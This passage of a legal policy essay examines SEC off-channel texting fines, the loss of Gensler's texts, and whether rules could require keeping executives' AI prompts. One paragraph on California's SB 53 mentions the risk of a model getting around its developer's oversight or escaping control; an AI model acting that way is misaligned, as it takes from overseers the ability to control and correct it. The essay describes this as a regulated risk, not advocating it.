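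Defenders of the fines point mostly to harm to investigations, and JPMorgan is not the only example. In 2021 the SEC subpoenaed documents from Atom Investors, an investment adviser, for an investigation into someone else. Atom had not kept some of the messages the agency wanted, including some that senior management had sent or received, and it reported this to the SEC's staff. The SEC settled with Atom in September 2024 without a fine or an admission. The evidence is thinner in other cases, such as Blackstone's, where the SEC found only that recordkeeping failures at the firm and its affiliates "may have impacted" its ability to investigate.

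The clearest link between texting and investors' losses comes from a case outside the settlement rounds. The SEC (2025) sued Arete Wealth Management, a broker-dealer, and several of its former representatives over sales of shares in Zona Energy, an oil and gas company. According to the complaint, customers the representatives solicited lost nearly all the money they put into Zona. The SEC alleged that the representatives used text messages to hide their solicitations from the firm. It also alleged that many employees, including Arete's chief executive, discussed business on personal phones without keeping the messages.

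If these allegations are true, customers lost money because the investment was a fraud, whatever app the representatives used. But recording would have given Arete's compliance staff a chance to see the solicitations, and the representatives might not have made them on a recorded channel.

"Direct investor harm" is also a poor test for a recordkeeping rule. If the SEC charged firms only when it could show what the missing messages had contained, the firms that deleted messages most thoroughly would be the least likely to be charged.

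The critics' complaint about the size of the fines is more convincing than their complaint that the cases consumed too much of the agency's time. The fines seem to have depended more on the size of the firm than on any damage done. But firms searched their own employees' phones and accepted standard terms, so these cases probably took the SEC less time than most.

### Are the rules too vague to enforce?

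Arete also tested the objection that firms could not know which messages to keep. It asked the court to dismiss the recordkeeping charge, the only one it faced, on the ground that the phrase "business as such" in Rule 17a-4 was unconstitutionally vague. It argued that no court had interpreted the phrase, that the SEC had given no meaningful guidance, and that the agency had extended the rule to texts through settlements. It also cited the criticisms by Atkins, Peirce and Uyeda.

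The judge rejected the argument in late February 2026. In the passages that Choe and Patrone quote, the court found it "difficult to imagine" what the phrase could mean except broker-dealer matters. The judge reproduced one representative's text exchange in the opinion and found that the messages dealt with soliciting customers, investments, approvals and fundraising. The judge also rejected the defense that everyone was doing it, because misconduct does not become excusable when it recurs. The judge noted that the commissioners' criticisms had called for modernizing the rules, but wrote that for now "the rules say what they say".

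The ruling came early in the case, when a judge asks only whether the SEC's allegations would amount to a violation if true, and it does not bind other courts. The messages were also easy to classify, because asking a customer to invest is clearly part of a broker's business. The judge did not have to decide whether a trader's complaint about a boss is a business record. A firm that lost only messages of that kind would have a better argument than Arete did.

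The ruling may matter more for individuals. The SEC had charged the representatives with aiding and abetting Arete's recordkeeping failure. The representatives knew that Arete banned texting and had texted to avoid its review. The judge inferred from this that they knew the firm would not keep the messages, and so let the charge proceed. The attestations that managing directors signed in the earlier cases might have supported a similar inference, so the SEC may have had a better chance of charging senior staff than its record suggests.

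Perera (2026) reported in *Arete Wealth, GC Can't Slip SEC Claims In Offering Fraud Suit* that the court dismissed some claims about off-channel communications, including a theory that two representatives had committed securities fraud by using those channels to hide their conduct.

The SEC's position is now awkward. Less than two months after the ruling, it blamed the off-channel, crypto and dealer cases on "a misinterpretation of the federal securities laws" in its fiscal 2025 results. The sentence covered all three groups, so it is unclear how far the SEC meant it to apply to text messages. Yet when the SEC amended its complaint against Arete in April 2025, it kept the recordkeeping charge, although this was a convenient chance to drop it.

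### Firms that settled too early

Firms that settled before January 2025 can fairly complain that they accepted heavier undertakings than firms that settled later. In the Apex Clearing case, the Fifth Circuit described the inequity as undisputed.

The SEC refused to change the earlier settlements because, it said, settlements have to be final. ThinkAdvisor reports that the agency said a firm that settles accepts the risk that others will later get a better deal, and that it did not agree that the early firms were being penalized for settling first. Its enforcement staff warned that granting the requests would prompt many more. Atkins had not yet taken office when the SEC voted in April 2025, so Uyeda must have been in the majority, even though he had called the fines astonishing.

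Peirce, the dissenter, agreed that the firms had not met the usual legal test for reopening a settlement, but she would have helped them under a broader rule that lets the SEC depart from its normal procedures in the interests of justice.

In June 2025 the SEC refused to modify its settlement with Kroll, one of the two credit rating agencies that had settled in September 2023. The SEC said that Kroll was already a rating agency when it settled and had not claimed that its status or size had changed, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Denies Requests to Modify More Texting Settlements* (2025). Kroll's violations also involved senior executives and heads of rating groups, who had texted about credit ratings.

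Apex also lost in court in August 2026. The judges sympathized, writing that the firms in the January round had been lucky to be caught in a later wave. But they held that the SEC may settle on different terms with different firms, even in a single sweep, because each firm has to agree to its own settlement, as Apex had.

That answers the legal question better than the one about fairness, since a broker-dealer that is offered standard terms in a sweep can refuse them only by fighting its regulator in court. There may have been a good reason for the difference. A&O Shearman suggested that the January firms might already have made many of the changes the SEC wanted, so a consultant would have added little. But the SEC did not give that explanation.

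### The SEC chair's own texts

While the SEC was fining firms for losing executives' texts, its technology staff erased those of its own chair, Gary Gensler. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Special Review* (2025) reports that on 6 July 2023 Gensler's official phone stopped communicating with the system that managed the agency's phones, though it otherwise worked normally. On 8 August the SEC announced another round of off-channel fines. Two days later its technology office began automatically wiping any phone that had been out of contact for 45 days, assuming that nobody was using it.

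On 6 September Gensler noticed that the SEC's apps had disappeared from his phone. The automatic wipe had left his texts intact, and staff could still have saved them. But in their hurry to get the phone working, they reset it to factory settings, which erased everything. The last backup was from October 2022, so almost eleven months of messages were lost.

Four internal reports had listed the phone as inactive, and a contractor had overlooked an automated email about it. The SEC returned the phone to the vendor nine days before reporting the loss to the inspector general's office in January 2024, so he could not examine it. The SEC did not notify the National Archives, which oversees federal records, until June 2025.

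The SEC recovered some of Gensler's messages from the people he had texted, much as the CFTC had found traders' deleted messages through third parties. Gensler's staff listed the 34 employees they thought he texted most, but they didn't ask him and left out the other commissioners. The inspector general reviewed about 1,500 recovered texts and concluded that most were federal records and that most of the missing ones probably were too. Gensler and his staff said he usually texted about matters such as scheduling, but the inspector general also found several substantive exchanges with senior officials.

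The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation accused the SEC of concealing a "massive double standard". The inspector general found that the loss of Gensler's texts was inadvertent and attributed it to the technology office. Gensler had also texted on an official phone that the agency was supposed to back up, which is quite different from traders moving their conversations to Signal.

The charge of a double standard is stronger against the SEC as an agency. The SEC could fine a firm for missing records without showing intent, and its case against DBRS included phones that staff had wiped with the compliance department's approval. Different laws govern federal agencies, and the inspector general's remedy was five recommendations, which the SEC accepted.

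The SEC had also banned texting on its phones on 31 July 2023 but postponed enforcement, so for the last five weeks before the loss its rule was about as ineffective as JPMorgan's. The SEC removed the texting app from most phones in March 2024. Banks could not have fully copied this, because their staff were texting on phones the banks did not own.

The SEC had a special program to preserve the messages of about 200 senior officials, including Gensler. Its staff also failed to back up the phones of about 40 others, and by July 2025 the agency had reported possible losses from 21 phones. The SEC had recognized that its leaders' messages mattered most, but it did not back up their phones routinely.

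This supports the argument that keeping every business text is difficult, since an agency that was fining others for not doing so failed to keep all its own chair's texts. It does not excuse the banks, whose staff chose to use unrecorded channels.

### Where enforcement stands in late 2026

As far as is known, the SEC has announced no off-channel sweep since January 2025. The obvious reason is the change of leadership. Paul, Weiss' *SEC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* reports that Atkins signaled he would not keep the focus on recordkeeping, and suggests that staff cuts probably contributed to a broader decline in enforcement. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC FY 2024 Enforcement Results* argued that the off-channel sweeps "had probably run their course anyway". That is plausible for the largest banks, most of which had already settled, but less convincing for smaller firms, where FINRA has continued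 to find violations.

The agency's results show how much enforcement in general has fallen. The SEC (2026) published its fiscal 2026 figures on 10 November.

| | Year to September 2025 | Year to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All enforcement actions | 456 | 348 |
| Standalone actions | 303 | 235 |
| Civil penalties | $1.3bn | $343m |
| Standalone actions that charged an individual | About two-thirds | Two-thirds |

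The first column includes the last months of Gensler's term, when the SEC rushed to file cases. Its penalty figure leaves out judgments in the long-running Stanford fraud case and sums the SEC treated as already satisfied by other courts. Including both would raise it to $7.2 billion. Even so, the penalties for all of fiscal 2026 came to less than a third of what 16 firms agreed to pay on a single day in September 2022.

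Under Atkins, the SEC says it wants to hold individuals accountable, which the off-channel campaign rarely did. Its stated priorities are fraud, insider trading, market manipulation and similar misconduct. An executive therefore has more reason to fear being personally charged with fraud, but less reason to fear SEC action over missing records of it.

Trade groups have asked the SEC to loosen the rules themselves. SIFMA, which represents brokers and banks, wants the recordkeeping rules modernized. By March 2026 the SEC had not indicated that it would formally consider amendments, according to Choe and Patrone, though officials had invited firms to talk. On 1 May the Investment Company Institute (ICI), which represents fund managers, and the Investment Adviser Association wrote jointly about the advisers' rule, which dates from 1961. ICI's *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules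 for 21st Century* (2026) summarizes their requests that the SEC stop holding firms liable regardless of effort and create a safe harbor, a set of steps that would protect a firm from charges if it followed them.

A safe harbor would have helped Qatalyst, but its value would depend on the steps it required. If those were only policies and signatures, it would have protected JPMorgan as well. Also requiring regular checks of phones, including those of senior staff, would separate the two firms much better.

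The duty remains in the meantime, and the Fifth Circuit's August 2026 ruling still described firms as required to preserve business messages on employees' personal devices. But with Peirce gone, Atkins and Uyeda now decide whether to enforce that duty, and both have criticized the campaign.

Firms would still be unwise to stop archiving. The SEC has at least five years to bring most cases, and Patterson Belknap's *SEC Enforcement Results for FY 2025* notes that new leadership could return to a more aggressive approach. The next presidential term begins in January 2029, so an SEC under a new chair could still bring cases over messages that firms fail to keep today. FINRA also enforces its own recordkeeping rule against brokers, though the SEC oversees it and it has no authority over firms that are only investment advisers.

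The campaign therefore depended heavily on who ran the agency. According to Choe and Patrone, the SEC began applying the old rules to all kinds of electronic messages in 2021, under Gensler, and stopped bringing such cases when he left. Congress did not have to act either time. If a single agency decides whether to enforce a recording duty meant to bind powerful people, that duty can lapse in the same way without being repealed.

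## Who must already keep records of AI use?

Financial firms have one of the clearest duties in the United States to keep records of AI use. If a banker sends a client an email about a trade that an AI model drafted, the bank must keep the email, but neither the SEC nor FINRA has settled whether it must also keep the prompt that the banker typed to get the draft. The main laws for frontier developers mostly concern safety plans, testing and accidents, and leave each company to decide whether to log its own staff's prompts.

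A recording duty binds a chief executive only if it covers the AI use itself, applies at every rank, lets someone outside the company read the records, and carries a penalty large enough to affect behavior. The financial rules meet these conditions fairly well for messages between people. The main uncertainty is whether an exchange with a model counts as a message.

### Is a prompt a communication?

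Rule 17a-4 requires a broker-dealer to keep the communications it sends and receives about its "business as such". In *AI Prompts and Responses*, Diamond and Sheridan use a hypothetical case to test whether that wording covers AI prompts and answers. A compliance officer asks a personal ChatGPT account to draft the firm's procedure for reviewing employees' securities trades. The firm adopts the draft, which turns out to lack key elements. FINRA asks who wrote it, and the officer has kept neither the prompts nor the answers.

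One argument against treating prompts as communications is that people communicate with other people and merely give commands to software. Few people would call a search query or a spreadsheet formula a communication, and a prompt may be no different. Diamond and Sheridan add that the rule expressly includes "inter-office memoranda", and that these may be the only one-sided writings it covers. This second point seems weak, because a memorandum has readers and "including" usually introduces examples instead of a complete list.

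The officer's firm could also argue that its business "as such" is trading securities, and that a compliance procedure is not part of it. Arete, the broker-dealer that the SEC sued in 2025, made a similar argument about text messages on compliance matters and outside sales. The judge rejected it at that early stage of the case, so a firm that relied on this argument for prompts would be taking a risk.

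In one of their weaker arguments on the other side, Diamond and Sheridan suggest that a prompt to a public chatbot is an indirect message to the staff of the company that runs it, because those staff maintain the system and sometimes review what users type. By that reasoning, a search query would be a message to the search company's staff. The argument also fails when a bank runs a model on its own servers, since nothing leaves the bank.

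FINRA already treats a chatbot's answers to customers as the firm's communications, which the firm must keep. That position does not settle whether a firm must also keep an employee's private exchanges with a model, because the employee is the only person who reads the answers.

The best argument for keeping prompts is the rule's purpose. The compliance officer's prompts would show what the officer asked for, how closely the officer checked the answers, and whether the firm had tried to write a reasonable procedure. Staff who can discard their prompts can hide how they reached a decision. But an investigator would also want to see employees' discarded notes, and a rule about communications does not obviously cover those.

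The wording of Rule 17a-4 seems to favor the firms on private exchanges with a model, while its purpose favors the regulators. Diamond and Sheridan do not take a side, but they advise firms that want little legal risk to allow only approved AI tools that save prompts and answers, and to supervise their use. They also think the SEC's current leaders are unlikely to bring expensive cases over unsaved prompts, though later leaders might.

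The gap matters most when the model does work that a colleague used to do. Suppose a managing director wants to send a client a letter that explains a loss without mentioning that the bank had known about the risk. If the director texts a junior banker to ask for the letter, the bank must keep the text because it is an internal business communication. If the director asks a model instead, rejects two drafts and emails the third, the bank must keep the email but perhaps not the request, even though the instruction to leave out the risk would be the best evidence that the director meant to mislead the client.

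The junior banker could also have objected to the request, or remembered it when an investigator called. Using AI instead removes that potential witness, which is the loss Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worried about, though on a much smaller scale than a coup.

Swap dealers may face a broader duty, because the CFTC's Regulation 23.201 covers records of "all activities" related to the swap business as well as communications. On that wording, a trader who uses a model to price a swap is arguably carrying out such an activity, even if nobody else sees the prompt. A firm could reply that the activity was the quote and the prompt was preparation for it.

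### Summaries that nobody sends

Meeting software can now transcribe a call, summarize it and list what people agreed to do. In *How and When SEC Recordkeeping Rules May Apply to AI-Generated Content*, Kumayama, Michael and colleagues (2024) examined these tools in Zoom and Microsoft's office software. They concluded that a summary that stays inside the application is probably not a communication, because the broker-dealer and adviser rules both cover communications "sent" and "received". If someone emails the summary to a colleague, it becomes a written communication, and the firm must keep it if its subject falls within the rules. The firm's email archive would normally capture it automatically.

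On this view, AI summaries create little new work for compliance departments. By the same reasoning, firms would not have to keep records of most prompts and answers, which also stay inside the application until someone forwards them.

The law firm Cooley accepts this reasoning for communications but argues that it covers only part of an investment adviser's duties. Rule 204-2 lists many records besides communications, and the definition of a record includes transcribed information "in ordinary or machine language". An unsent transcript can therefore be a required record if it is the only or most complete evidence of something on that list.

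Advisers, for example, must document the annual review of their compliance policies. A large adviser that writes a formal report probably doesn't need a transcript of the review meeting to comply with this rule. But the chief compliance officer of a newly registered adviser might conduct the whole review on one call with a lawyer and write nothing down. A transcript of that call may then be the record the law requires, and deleting it may be a violation.

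Cooley applies the same test to discipline. An adviser must record any breach of its code of ethics and its response. If a committee discusses a breach and decides on a punishment while an AI notetaker is running, and nobody writes minutes, the transcript may be the only record of the breach and the punishment. The adviser could avoid having to keep the transcript by writing proper minutes.

This is hard to apply call by call, and Cooley tells advisers to decide in advance which kinds of call an AI notetaker may join. It also warns that keeping everything is risky, because an examiner who obtains a transcript can use it against the firm even if the firm didn't have to keep it. The firm may prefer to switch off the notetaker for calls with its lawyers and for compliance committee meetings.

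That is sensible advice to a client, but it shows a weakness in any duty that applies only to records a firm happens to make. Senior people attend the meetings where a transcript would be most revealing, and they can often decide not to have one. The adviser rule would still require a record of certain decisions, but that record would be minutes the participants wrote themselves.

### What the regulators have said

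The regulators mostly repeat that their existing rules apply to AI. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its guidance for 2026, describes its rules as technologically neutral and reminds firms that generative AI can raise issues of supervision, communications and recordkeeping. It then lists practices that firms "may want to consider", such as monitoring prompts and answers, which may involve storing logs of both and tracking which model version staff used and when.

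A broker-dealer does not break a rule by ignoring this suggestion to keep prompt logs. But if it uses AI to review its brokers' messages, it would find it hard to defend that system in a dispute about supervision without a record of what the AI flagged.

Text logs may also be insufficient for AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf with some independence. FINRA warns that it can be difficult to trace how an agent reached a result over many steps, and suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. If a managing director told an agent to rebalance a fund, a useful record would include the trades the agent placed and the data it opened, as well as the director's one-line instruction.

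At a New York conference on AI in finance, Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, said that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. He also wanted firms to have people accountable for the results of their AI processes. Neither statement settles whether firms must save prompts. Even under a rule that treats all technology alike, that depends on whether typing to a machine counts as communicating.

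Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's Division of Investment Management, acknowledged that firms were unsure which electronic communications the adviser rule covers. Choe and Patrone report that he thought AI-generated records had made the problem worse. Proskauer's *SEC Division of Investment Management Director Brian Daly Signals Innovation-Forward Agenda* quotes his view that the rule "still reflects a paper-based mindset". He wanted any update to the rule to work on every platform.

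Daly also quoted a 2005 speech in which the SEC's general counsel asked whether an email counts as regulatory correspondence. Regulators had made so little progress since then that Daly spoke of "a lost generation", according to a summary on JD Supra. If the SEC takes as long to settle the rules for prompts, staff will have used AI models for many years before firms know which records to keep.

In July 2023 the SEC proposed requiring AI records of a kind, as part of a rule on predictive analytics, the software that broker-dealers and advisers use to predict or steer what investors do. The rule was mainly meant to stop firms from using these tools to put their own interests ahead of their customers'. According to Kumayama and colleagues, firms would have had to keep their disclosures to investors, their tests of the technology, their assessments of each conflict of interest, and a record of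 each time someone overrode the technology.

Most of these records would have documented the tools, not the people using them. The proposal would not have required firms to keep every prompt an employee typed into a chatbot. The record of overrides would have come closest to what someone investigating an executive would want, because it would have shown when a person changed what the software did. But the proposal covered technology used with investors, so it probably would not have applied to an executive's private use of a model for planning or research. The SEC has since withdrawn the proposal.

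The SEC's examination priorities for fiscal 2027, released on 23 October 2026, include checking whether firms' use of AI fits their existing compliance and supervision duties, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*. Examiners will also check whether firms describe their use of AI truthfully to investors. If a firm has kept its prompt logs, an examiner could compare them with its claims.

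In Britain, the FCA puts more weight on senior managers. On 19 October 2026 it published examples of good and bad practice, covered in National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. It planned no new rules, but it praised firms whose senior managers took reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their own areas. It also found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, and some had gaps in documentation because they lacked formal processes for testing and approving AI uses. Under this approach, a regulator can question a named person about a department's use of AI, but pays no special attention to that person's own prompts.

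### What the industry wants left out

SIFMA, the trade group for brokers and banks, has asked the SEC to exempt AI use from its recordkeeping rules. SIFMA made the request in *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker-Dealers* (2025), a letter to SEC Chairman Paul Atkins. According to Gibson Dunn's *SIFMA Asks the SEC to Significantly Reduce Recordkeeping Obligations for Brokers* (2025), the proposed amendments would expressly exclude what staff type into AI tools and the tools' answers, as well as AI-generated meeting summaries, transcripts and recordings.

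The managing director's instruction to leave out the risk would then clearly be exempt. The email to the client should still be a required record, because SIFMA would keep the duty for written messages to customers about the firm's securities business. But an exemption for "outputs" would need careful drafting, or a firm could argue that a letter written by a model was exempt even after someone sent it.

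The proposal would also require a broker-dealer to keep a message only if at least one person in the conversation had to be registered with the firm. Traders and brokers must register, but some executives of a large bank's parent company may not have to. Two such executives could discuss the securities business in writing without creating a record the firm had to keep.

SIFMA stresses that firms would still have to supervise their staff, but argues that each firm should decide how. The texting cases are a reason to be cautious about giving firms that discretion, because JPMorgan and Senvest both had written policies that looked strict and neither firm enforced them on its senior people.

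The industry's best argument is cost. SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* reports that individual broker-dealers, including some that are also advisers, spend between $80,000 and about $37 million a year storing communications, and that investment advisers spend between about $500,000 and more than $10 million. At $37 million a year, a firm spends as much on storage in three and a half years as the largest banks each paid the SEC in fines.

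In a follow-up described in *SIFMA Urges SEC to Overhaul Communications Retention Rules*, firms estimated that limiting the duty to registered people would cut the volume of stored messages by 15% to 45% and save the largest firms up to $5.5 million a year. These firms want the rules changed. Their estimates cover all communications, so they do not show what it would cost to keep prompts, which SIFMA mentions mainly as a growing source of questions for compliance staff.

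ICI and the Investment Adviser Association raised AI more briefly in their joint letter of May 2026. They complained about the "proliferation and types of data generated", according to Law360's *AI Heightens Old Compliance Risks for Investment Advisers* (2026). ICI also argued that stored messages create privacy and security risks that could hurt ordinary investors. This concern applies strongly to prompts, because staff paste client names, account details and half-finished plans into AI models. A complete log would be valuable to a thief.

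Theodore Edwards, the lawyer who wrote the Law360 article, recommends that an adviser keep an AI model's output whenever it would have to keep the same document if a human had written it. For riskier uses, he says, the adviser may also want to keep prompts, earlier drafts and the files that staff gave the model. He considers it essential that the adviser's AI platform can retain records and support audits.

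He also says that when a model runs on an employee's own device, the firm has to make sure the data reaches a central store, either automatically or through regular manual exports. Manual exports depend on the employee. Senvest's emergency rule similarly depended on staff copying their texts to work email, and none of them did. An executive running a private copy of a model would present the same problem, so an automatic connection would be much safer.

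The SEC seems likely to loosen at least one rule. *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* (Corso, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that the agency had told the White House it could soon propose changes to the adviser rule that would reduce "compliance burdens". Those changes would not by themselves alter Rule 17a-4, which covers broker-dealers. Gibson Dunn expected Atkins to be receptive to SIFMA's broader request, but thought others at the SEC might resist because the agency had already modernized Rule 17a-4 in October 2022.

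### What the AI laws ask developers to keep

Europe's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the clearest example of a law requiring AI systems themselves to keep logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that built the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 puts a similar duty on organizations that use the system. A national authority can demand the provider's logs. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

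These duties would rarely cover a chief executive's conversations with a model. A system counts as high-risk because of its purpose, such as screening job applicants, scoring a person's credit or helping the police assess evidence. A company that used a model to rank job candidates would have to keep logs, including of a director's use of the tool, but Article 12 would not apply if the director asked a general chatbot how to weaken a competitor. The EU has also postponed the start of the high-risk duties.

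The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers train. Developers must document how they trained and tested a model and give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. For the most capable models, they must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. None of these rules requires a log of who used the model and what they asked.

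The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer's lawyers might argue that the exemption covers much of its staff's use of an unreleased model. The argument would be fairly strong for an engineer testing the model and much weaker for a chief executive using it to prepare for a merger, which is ordinary business rather than development.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than a set amount of computing power to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. These developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of these internal risks, normally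 every three months.

This gives a public body some regular information about what happens inside the companies before a model's release. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and it covers only certain kinds of harm, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. An executive's use of a model to spy on a rival or mislead a regulator would usually fall well short of that definition. A developer could explain in its framework whether it logs executives' prompts, but SB 53 does not require it to.

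SB 53 contains one retention duty. A developer that removes trade secrets or other sensitive passages from a document before publishing it must keep the full version for five years. This may let the state find out later what the company left out of its safety documents, but not what its leaders asked its models to do. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours of establishing that one has occurred. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary and does not itself give anyone the power to fine a company that ignores it.

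The table applies the four conditions to each duty. The entries on prompts under the financial rules are readings of unsettled law.

| Duty | Must AI use be recorded? | Are senior staff covered? | Can an outsider inspect? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4, broker-dealers | Sent messages, yes; prompts, unresolved | Yes | SEC and FINRA | Fines, up to $125m per bank from the SEC in the texting cases |
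| SEC Rule 204-2, advisers | Sent messages on listed subjects; some unsent transcripts | Yes | SEC | Fines |
| CFTC Regulation 23.201, swap dealers | Arguably, if part of the swap business | Yes | CFTC and Department of Justice | Fines |
| FINRA's guidance on AI | Suggested, not required | No separate treatment | FINRA, if the firm keeps logs | None for ignoring the suggestion |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Yes, events in the system | Only if they use such a system | National authorities | Up to €15m or 3% of turnover |
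| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No, only documentation and incidents | Not specifically | AI Office, for the documentation | Up to €15m or 3% of turnover |
| California SB 53 | No, only risk assessments and incidents | Not specifically | The state receives summaries | Up to $1m per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | No, only safety protocols and incidents | Not specifically | The state receives reports | Up to $1m, then $3m |

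The financial rules are the only ones in the table that are already in force and clearly cover some of what a chief executive writes with a model's help. They mostly cover only what is sent. They usually do not apply to executives at frontier developers, because a company does not need to register with the SEC or CFTC to train a model.

The penalties also differ greatly relative to a company's size. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU maximum would be $600 million, or 3%. Even a large fine for failing to document a model's training would not make the company save its chief executive's prompts.

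### Chats in court

Courts can make people hand over AI chats that already exist. In February 2026, a federal court in New York decided *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal case. The defense claimed that attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's confidential dealings with a lawyer out of evidence, covered documents that came from a generative AI system. Diamond and Sheridan report that the court rejected the claim, even though the documents had later gone to the defendant's lawyers.

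The ruling means that an executive who asks a public chatbot for legal advice should not assume that the exchange will stay private. Diamond and Sheridan also argue that it supports treating prompts as communications under Rule 17a-4. They reason that using AI could destroy the privilege only if humans were able to view the chats. That inference seems too strong, because a person can lose confidentiality by giving information to an outside company, whether or not any employee there reads it.

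*Heppner* may be less useful against a frontier developer's own executives. When they use an in-house model, no outside company receives the prompt, so their lawyers would have a better argument that the exchange stayed confidential. The lawyers would still have to explain why a conversation with a model deserves the same protection as one with a lawyer. A court might be sympathetic if the executive were preparing questions for the company's counsel, but a request to draft a misleading letter to a regulator would be much harder to protect.

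Privilege determines only who may read a record that someone has kept. In general, companies in the United States must preserve relevant evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit or an investigation. That duty could stop a developer from deleting an executive's existing chats after a subpoena arrived. But it would not recover the previous year's prompts if the company had never logged them, and the executive would know that before typing them.

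## Could a US regulator lawfully impose such records on AI developers?

Congress could probably require frontier developers to log what their executives ask the models and to hand over the logs on request, but no federal agency clearly has the power to impose that duty today. The Supreme Court has allowed broad record-keeping requirements, but it has restricted how inspectors can demand records and how agencies can collect fines.

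### No license to attach the duty to

The SEC could ask JPMorgan's brokerage for messages because the firm had registered with it. Goldsmith Romero described the CFTC's oversight as something the banks "signed up for when they registered". The banks had little choice if they wanted the business, but they knew the terms, and a firm that refused inspection could lose its registration.

AI developers have accepted no such terms. In December 2026 states were still legislating "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). No federal statute appears to require a company to register before it trains or uses a frontier model.

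*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the progressive Center for American Progress, disagrees in part. It argues that the administration's framework for frontier models, reportedly finalized in August but not published, is voluntary in name only. Companies may well feel they cannot refuse it, but an unpublished voluntary framework gives an agency no rule to enforce against a company that deletes a log.

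The leading bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would not license developers either, only the independent organizations that assess the largest ones. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework that covers how it decides whether to use a model internally. It would also have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it followed that framework on catastrophic risks. The auditor would have little reason to read a chief executive's prompts about a competitor.

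Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that is closer to a license. It would require developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That would control a model's release, but the testing would not reveal how the company's leaders use the model.

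The nearest existing power may be the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to keep records and submit reports for national defense. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to make developers report on large training runs, under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Another president could try to use the act on AI developers again if Congress keeps it in force, but connecting a log of executives' everyday prompts to defense production would be hard.

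### Can an inspector demand the logs?

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes, but the Supreme Court allows some inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had asked the owner of a Brooklyn junkyard for his license and his "police book", a record of vehicles and parts that state law required him to keep. He had neither. They searched the yard and found stolen vehicles.

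The Court upheld the search. It held that such inspections are lawful if the government has a substantial interest in regulating the business, if warrantless inspections are necessary to make the regulation work, and if the statute limits inspectors' discretion enough to replace a warrant. Congress could draft an AI law that meets these conditions, but it would be harder to show that AI development is closely regulated.

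*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) makes it unlikely for now that courts would treat AI development as a closely regulated industry. Los Angeles required hotels to keep details of their guests for 90 days and show them to police on demand. A hotel operator who refused could go to jail. The Supreme Court struck down the demand provision by five votes to four because operators had no chance to contest a demand before facing punishment. It listed only four industries that it had ever treated as closely regulated: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. Since hotels did not qualify, AI developers, which do not even need a license, would almost certainly not qualify either. A detailed licensing statute would improve the government's case, because the Court has considered both how thorough an industry's regulation is and how long it has existed.

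*Patel* is only a limited obstacle to such a rule, because the hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the register and the Court left it in place. The Court accepted that police could use an administrative subpoena, which an official can issue without probable cause, provided the hotel can ask a neutral decision-maker to review it before any penalty. An AI regulator could use the same procedure.

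The drawback is that a subpoena gives a chief executive warning, and so time to have the log altered. For hotels, the Court said an officer could guard the register until the hearing. For a usage log, a law could require storage that nobody at the developer can overwrite, much as the SEC already does for some electronic archives, so that a few weeks' delay would do little harm.

### Prompts that incriminate their author

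An executive whose prompts revealed a crime might invoke the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from forcing people to testify against themselves. A fruit wholesaler named Shapiro tried this when wartime price-control officials subpoenaed his sales records. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the privilege did not protect records the law had required him to keep.

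In *Grosso v. United States* (1968), a case about a tax on gamblers, the Court set three limits. The records must serve an essentially regulatory purpose, be of a kind that the regulated businesses customarily keep, and have some public character. The gambler won because the tax law was aimed at people who were very likely breaking other laws.

The Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination would usually not stop the government from obtaining executives' prompts. A log on the company's servers is a company record, and companies have no such privilege. The Supreme Court held in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that a person holding a company's records cannot refuse to produce them on the grounds that they are personally incriminating.

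*Shapiro* would matter for an executive who ran a private copy of a model and personally held the only log. The government would have a better case under a law covering all senior staff at large developers than under one written to catch suspected criminals. But a prompt typed alone looks more like a private note than a wholesaler's sales records do, and a court might find that it has no public character.

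### Who could impose the fine?

The banks settled, so no court had to decide whether the SEC could have fined them on its own authority. An AI developer with billions of dollars in revenue might challenge a fine in court.

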